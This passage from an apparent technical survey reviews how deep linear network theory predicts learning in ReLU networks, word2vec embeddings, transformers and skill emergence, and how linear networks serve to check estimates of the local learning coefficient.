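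Their simplest test adds a third input to XOR, equal to the target times a constant Δ. A linear network can now solve the task for any Δ above zero, using only the third input. Jarvis and colleagues compared two gated networks:

- Two paths, one for the examples with target 1 and one for those with target −1. The XOR inputs cancel within each path, so each path has a mode of strength Δ/2 that depends only on the third input.
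- Four paths, one for each example. Each has a mode of strength √(2 + Δ²)/4.

The strengths are equal when Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82. The four-path network learns faster below that value, and the two-path network learns faster above it. In simulations, a ReLU network with 128 hidden units closely followed whichever gated network was faster. When Δ = 0.5, for example, the strengths are 0.25 and 0.375, so the ReLU network learns a nonlinear solution although a linear one fits the data perfectly. Linear theory alone would predict the wrong function here.

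In a larger task, the network received an object and one of three contexts and had to output the object's properties. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. A linear network cannot learn the context-specific properties, because it can only add a contribution from the object to one from the context. The ReLU network behaved like a gated network with four paths, rather than developing a separate module for each context. Three of the paths were each open in two contexts and partly corrected one another's errors. This sharing of paths between contexts was stronger with more contexts and more hidden layers.

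Saxe and colleagues treat the gates as part of the dataset, and so do Jarvis and colleagues. In the XOR and context tasks, the gates also stay fixed from the start of training, whereas a real ReLU unit's gate depends on weights that are changing. For harder cases, Jarvis and colleagues suggest finding the gates by clustering the activity of a ReLU network, which requires training that network first. The exact solutions also require the data matrices of the different paths to share the same singular directions, and the weights to align with them. Gated networks can therefore be used to explain how a given pattern of gates affects learning, but they can be used to predict which pattern will emerge only when there are few enough candidates to compare, as in the XOR example.

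### ReLU networks that train like linear ones

Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network without biases can train exactly like a linear network if the inputs x and −x are equally common and the target is odd. Under these conditions, xxᵀ and yx are the same at x and −x, so their averages over the half of the input space that activates a unit equal their averages over the whole dataset. Every unit's training therefore depends on the same two averages.

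Each ReLU unit is active on only half the data, so learning takes twice as long. In the earlier example, with starting weights √2 times as large, the mode with s = 1 would reach half its target at about 6.9 instead of 3.45. The theorem also assumes that the starting weights have rank one, with the positive and negative outgoing weights equal in total size. Zhang and colleagues justify these assumptions by showing that small random weights approach rank one early in training, and that in a wide layer the positive and negative weights nearly balance. In a simulation with ordinary small random weights, the trained weights differed from the prediction by less than 0.3 per cent.

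Some earlier theorists made their datasets symmetric by adding (−x, −y) for every example (x, y). Zhang and colleagues point out that, because of this equivalence, the added examples can prevent a two-layer network without biases from learning a nonlinear task that it might have learned from the original data. The equivalence also weakens some of the evidence for simplicity biases in nonlinear networks, because a proof that a ReLU network finds a linear solution on such data may only restate a fact about linear networks.

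Real datasets are never exactly symmetric. Zhang and colleagues moved one of six data points by a distance δ. The network first learned a nearly linear solution, stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, and then found a nonlinear one. The theorem does not apply to the XOR target, which is even rather than odd, and a ReLU network does learn it. The ReLU network's loss curve overlapped with those of four linear networks, each trained on one of the four examples, which agrees with the gated description.

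The equivalence does not extend to deeper networks, which can learn some nonlinear odd functions. When the target is linear and the inputs are symmetric, Zhang and colleagues found that the first and last layers of a deep ReLU network had rank one, as in a linear network, but the layers between them had rank two. One group of units carries the signal when it is positive and another when it is negative. They proved that if the weights reach this form, they keep it and the network trains like a linear one, but it is only a conjecture that the weights reach it.

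Most practical networks have biases. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* reports that, in experiments, ReLU networks with biases followed linear models more closely early in training than those without, including on image classification. On nonlinear tasks the match was temporary.

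## Predictions tested on word embeddings, transformers and other trained networks

The ReLU networks in the previous section mostly solved small artificial tasks. Researchers have also used linear theory to predict how networks learn from real text and images, and how they acquire skills that no linear network can represent. The strictest tests check a result computed from the data alone, while the weakest check only the direction of an effect.

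### Word embeddings

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training raises the dot product of two embeddings if the words often occur near each other and lowers it if they do not. After training, some differences between embeddings correspond to differences in meaning. For example, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", so the model can complete analogies by addition and subtraction.

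The model behind word2vec is a two-layer linear network, but its loss is logarithmic, so the solutions for squared error do not apply directly. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, used one matrix W for both layers, replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and weighted the word pairs so that very common ones do not dominate. Up to constants, the loss is then the sum of squared differences between WWᵀ and a target matrix M. If two words occur together r times as often as chance predicts, their entry in M is

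2(r − 1)/(r + 1).

Without a limit on the length of the embeddings, the optimum for word2vec itself is ln r, apart from the effect of its own weighting of pairs. The entry in M is close to ln r for moderate r. At r = 3, for example, the entry is 1 and ln r is 1.10. But for words that never occur together, the entry is −2 and ln r is minus infinity. This difference matters because practical embeddings are too short to match every entry, and a least-squares fit to ln r uses most of its capacity on such pairs.

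Training with M as the target is the two-layer problem from the section on staged learning, with the eigenvectors of M as the modes. From tiny starting weights of size σ, the model learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ in a time of about (1/λ)·ln(λ/σ²). Embeddings of length 200 can hold only the 200 strongest eigenvectors. For random starting weights, the derivation drops terms that become small, and Karkada and colleagues have not yet fully proved this step.

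The embeddings have length 200 and were trained on two billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table gives the share of analogies each method completed and how well its similarity scores agreed with human rankings on the WordSim353 test.

| Method | Analogies | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.682 |
| Direct factorisation of M | 66.3% | 0.683 |
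| Direct factorisation of ln r, negative entries set to zero | 50.6% | 0.690 |
| Direct factorisation of ln r | 8.4% | 0.221 |

The third row is a strict prediction because it uses only word counts and settings fixed beforehand, with no training and no constant fitted to word2vec. The calculation took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, while the trained models in the table ran for 12 hours. The analogies provide most of the evidence, since four of the five methods do about equally well on similarity. The growth of the singular values during training also matched the theory well, even though the experiments used small batches and ordinary starting weights.

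The strongest components correspond to recognisable topics (people's names, government, geography), while the hundredth has no clear theme. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between paired words in an analogy, such as "went" minus "going", is concentrated in a few of the strong components. Including more components at first strengthens this shared direction but eventually adds mostly noise. The highest signal-to-noise ratio roughly predicted how well the model completed each kind of analogy.

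Word2vec has no nonlinear units, so the success of linear theory there shows that it can describe a practical algorithm, but leaves open whether it also applies to networks with ReLUs. The clear stages of learning also depend on how word pairs are weighted. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) likewise finds that concepts emerge as principal components in a linear model of next-word prediction, but with one weighting of the squared loss, the model learned them all at the same time.

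### Skills in the parity task

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) introduced the linear model of emergence described in the first section and used it to predict the training of a ReLU network. Each input has 32 bits and a label that selects one of five skills. Each skill requires the network to compute the parity of three particular bits. Skill k appears with a probability proportional to k^(−1.6), so the most common skill accounts for 59 per cent of the examples and the rarest for 4.5 per cent.

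The linear model starts with the parity functions built in, and it learns each skill along the usual S-curve at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency. The ReLU network needs extra time to construct these functions, so Nam and colleagues trained a network on a single skill and slowed the linear model by a factor of 22 to match it. They kept that factor for a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on all five skills. The model predicts that the second to fifth skills take 3.0, 5.8, 9.2 and 13.1 times as long to appear as the first.

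The skills appeared at about the predicted times, but the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one. Several hidden units contribute to each skill, and the slowest give its learning curve a longer tail than in the model.

Nam and colleagues made similar predictions for the amount of data and the width of the network, again fitting each constant on one skill. The fitted values were 800 examples per skill for data and four hidden units per skill for width. Their abstract mentions a single fitted parameter, but they fitted one for each of the three resources. The data curves fit less well when examples are scarce. With half of the 800 examples, the model reaches 29 per cent of a skill's final strength, whereas the network learns less at first and then improves more abruptly. The width results varied a lot between runs, because the network sometimes learned a rare skill before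 a common one.

They also trained a transformer on five skills, with the frequency of the kth skill proportional to k^(−1.9). As predicted, the time at which each skill appeared grew as k^1.9, so the fifth took about 21 times as long to appear as the first.

The results for the later skills are real predictions, because the constants came from a separate network. But the ratios between the skills' learning times are weak evidence that layers matter, because any learner that needs a fixed number of examples of each skill would show the same ratios, whether or not it multiplies weights together. The shape of the curves is a more specific test, and the predictions match it less well. Nam and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that a model with ready-made skills works because the real network learns the skills on such different time scales that they hardly interfere. If so, the model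 should do worse when several skills are equally common.

Nam and colleagues also derived how the total loss falls when there are many skills. With these frequencies, it falls as training time to the power −0.375. They checked this law against simulations of the linear model, which tests the derivation but not whether the law applies to nonlinear networks.

### Rank growth in transformers

An attention head contains two products of weight matrices. One determines which other positions in the sequence a position draws on, and the other determines what information it takes from them. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied transformers in which all these matrices are diagonal and only the attention weights train. They proved that if the starting weights are small, each stage of training adds at most one nonzero coefficient, so the rank of at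 most one product across all the heads increases, and only by one. The rest of the network only has to be smooth for this to hold.

They then dropped the simplifications and trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using full matrices, Adam and ordinary starting weights. Because random starting weights have high rank, they measured the rank of the change in each product since the start. The stable rank of this change rose gradually during training but stayed low compared with that of the starting matrix. Yunis found that the effective rank of whole weight matrices falls, which is consistent with this result because a low-rank change that grows large enough will dominate a random matrix, even while the change itself is gaining rank.

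The theory preceded these measurements but predicted only their direction. It does not predict the timing of each stage or the final rank for a practical transformer, and its proof does not cover the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments. The best evidence comes from a six-layer vision transformer, where Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the scale of the starting weights. Smaller starting weights led to lower-rank changes and clearer stages, as the theory implies.

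In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) later tested whether a transformer learns about text in stages. They made artificial copies of WikiText-103 that kept only interactions among a limited number of words, such as pairs or triples. They then trained a four-layer transformer on the real text and measured its loss on the copies. The losses on all the copies fell together for about 20 passes through the data. The loss on the simplest copies stopped improving after about 60 passes, while the loss on copies with higher-order interactions kept falling.

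No linear model predicted this order, but its explanation in a toy model involves the same feedback between layers. The toy model has quadratic units and skip connections, so its last layer can learn pairwise interactions directly from the input. The gradient for an earlier layer has both that layer's weights and the next layer's weights as factors, so the earlier layer learns slowly at first. In a three-layer version, the layers began to change one after another, from last to first, and the loss plateaued before the network learned each higher order of interaction.

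### How concepts become directions

Analogies work in word2vec because "man" minus "woman" points in nearly the same direction as "king" minus "queen". In *How are linear representations learned?* (July 2026), Yang, Saxe and Latham gave a theory of how such shared directions form during training. Their example uses red and blue squares and circles. The direction from circle to square in the hidden layer can be different for red and blue shapes. They call the cosine similarity between these two directions the abstraction of the shape concept. When it is high, a linear classifier trained to separate red squares from red circles also tends to work on blue ones.

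The hidden vector for a shape can be split into a part that depends on shape, a part that depends on colour, and a part that depends on their combination. The combination part has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the other for the rest, as in XOR. If the parts are perpendicular, and ν is the strength of the combination part divided by that of the shape part, the abstraction is

(1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

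The solvable model is a two-layer linear network with squared error and two simplifying assumptions. The output layer is always the best one for the current hidden layer, as if it learned much faster. The data and starting weights also have a symmetry that keeps the parts from mixing. Each part then has a strength q in the hidden layer that obeys

dq/dt = 2γqxy/(1 + γq)²,

where x and y are its strengths in the inputs and the targets, and 1/γ is the size of a penalty on the output weights. Once γq is large, the rate is about 2xy/(γq), so q grows in proportion to √(xyt). If νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and targets, the ratio in the hidden layer therefore ends at √(νₓν_y). With νₓ = 1 and ν_y = ¼, the inputs have an abstraction of 0, the targets 0.6, and the hidden layer ends at 0.33.

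During training, the abstraction can be much higher than its final value of 0.33. While q is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2γxy, so if the shape part has the larger xy, it becomes large while the combination part is still negligible, which is another case of staged learning. With very small starting weights, the abstraction comes close to 1 and stays there for a time proportional to the logarithm of 1 over the starting scale, then falls towards 0.33. Anyone who stopped training during that time could mistake the high abstraction for the final value.

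The final ratio also depends on depth. If every layer amplifies a given mode by the same factor, the ratio in the last of L hidden layers ends at νₓ^(1/(L+1))·ν_y^(L/(L+1)). In the example, the final abstraction is 0.33 with one hidden layer, 0.43 with two and 0.52 with five, and it approaches the targets' value of 0.6 as L grows.

Yang and colleagues extended the equations to infinitely wide two-layer networks with nonlinear units. Networks with erf units, which have an S-shaped response, behave much like linear ones, while the behaviour of ReLU networks depends more on the inputs. If the targets contain no combination part, a linear network always ends with an abstraction of 1. Under some further symmetry assumptions, a ReLU network does so only if νₓ is at most 1, and its abstraction approaches −1 as νₓ grows. Yang and colleagues also proved that, for both erf and leaky ReLU units, abstraction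 cannot be stronger after the nonlinearity than before it.

Yang and colleagues tested the predictions from deep linear networks on small convolutional networks with skip connections, using images of three-dimensional shapes. Averaged over 20 runs, the highest abstraction reached during training was lower with larger initial weights. The final abstraction was higher in deeper networks and increased from one layer to the next. These results agree with the theory in direction, but Yang and colleagues did not predict the size of the effects.

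The result about nonlinear units was tested in large models by replacing the GELU units in one block with the identity function and measuring the activations just after it. In DINOv3, a vision transformer, the abstraction of shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, abstraction improved for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as the direction from an English word to its Spanish translation. Classifiers trained on these activations generalised at least as well for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point. The proof does not cover GELU, so the experiment tests whether the result extends to other units and provides little evidence about the linear solution.

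In recordings from macaques, two visual concepts were represented more abstractly in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. The depth result suggests this order, although many other theories of vision would predict it too. Yang and colleagues say the theory is limited mainly by its simplifying assumptions and by the difficulty of analysing deep nonlinear networks.

### Checking a measuring tool

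Deep linear networks can also be used to test a measuring tool, because the right answer for them is known. This use does not depend on their resemblance to nonlinear networks.

The local learning coefficient measures how degenerate a solution is, meaning how freely the weights can vary without much effect on the loss. The volume of the set of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε shrinks, where λ is the coefficient. For the loss w₁² + w₂², this set is a disc with area proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For the scalar network with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², it is a strip of width proportional to √ε along the hyperbola of solutions, so λ = ½. A one-layer model with a single weight also has λ = ½, so the network's second weight doubles the parameter count without changing the coefficient.

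In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it is smaller. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe, uses λ in place of the parameter count in its formula for generalisation error. Calculating λ exactly is usually intractable, but Aoyagi published exact values for deep linear networks in 2024.

In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) proposed an estimate that works for large networks. Starting from a trained network, it takes small noisy gradient steps that a penalty keeps close to the solution, and averages the loss along the way. With n training examples, the estimate is

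(n/ln n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution).

Estimates of the local learning coefficient were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports the same agreement. It also reports that, in small ReLU networks, small-batch gradients gave nearly the same estimates as an older method that uses full gradients.

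These checks are necessary because theory does not guarantee that the noisy steps sample the right weights. Standard proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with the weights, or impose similar limits. The loss of an L-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights, so its gradient can grow as the weights to the power 2L − 1. The gradient is cubic even in the two-layer scalar network, and the simplest sampling method of this kind is known to diverge under such conditions.

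In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) turned the check into a benchmark for sampling methods. They generated solutions of different degeneracy within the same linear network and compared five samplers. The most accurate was a version of noisy gradient descent that adapts its step size for each weight, as the optimiser RMSProp does. The benchmark covers only networks whose layers all have the same width.

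Researchers have since applied such estimates to networks where the true value is unknown. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower coefficients and higher test accuracy. Other groups have used changes in the coefficient during training to find changes in the behaviour of language models with up to 100 million parameters. There is little reason to trust a sampler on a transformer if it gives the wrong answer for a linear network. A sampler that is accurate for linear networks may still be wrong for a transformer, because nonlinear units introduce forms of degeneracy that no linear network has. For example, if a ReLU unit is inactive on every input, its weights can change without any effect.
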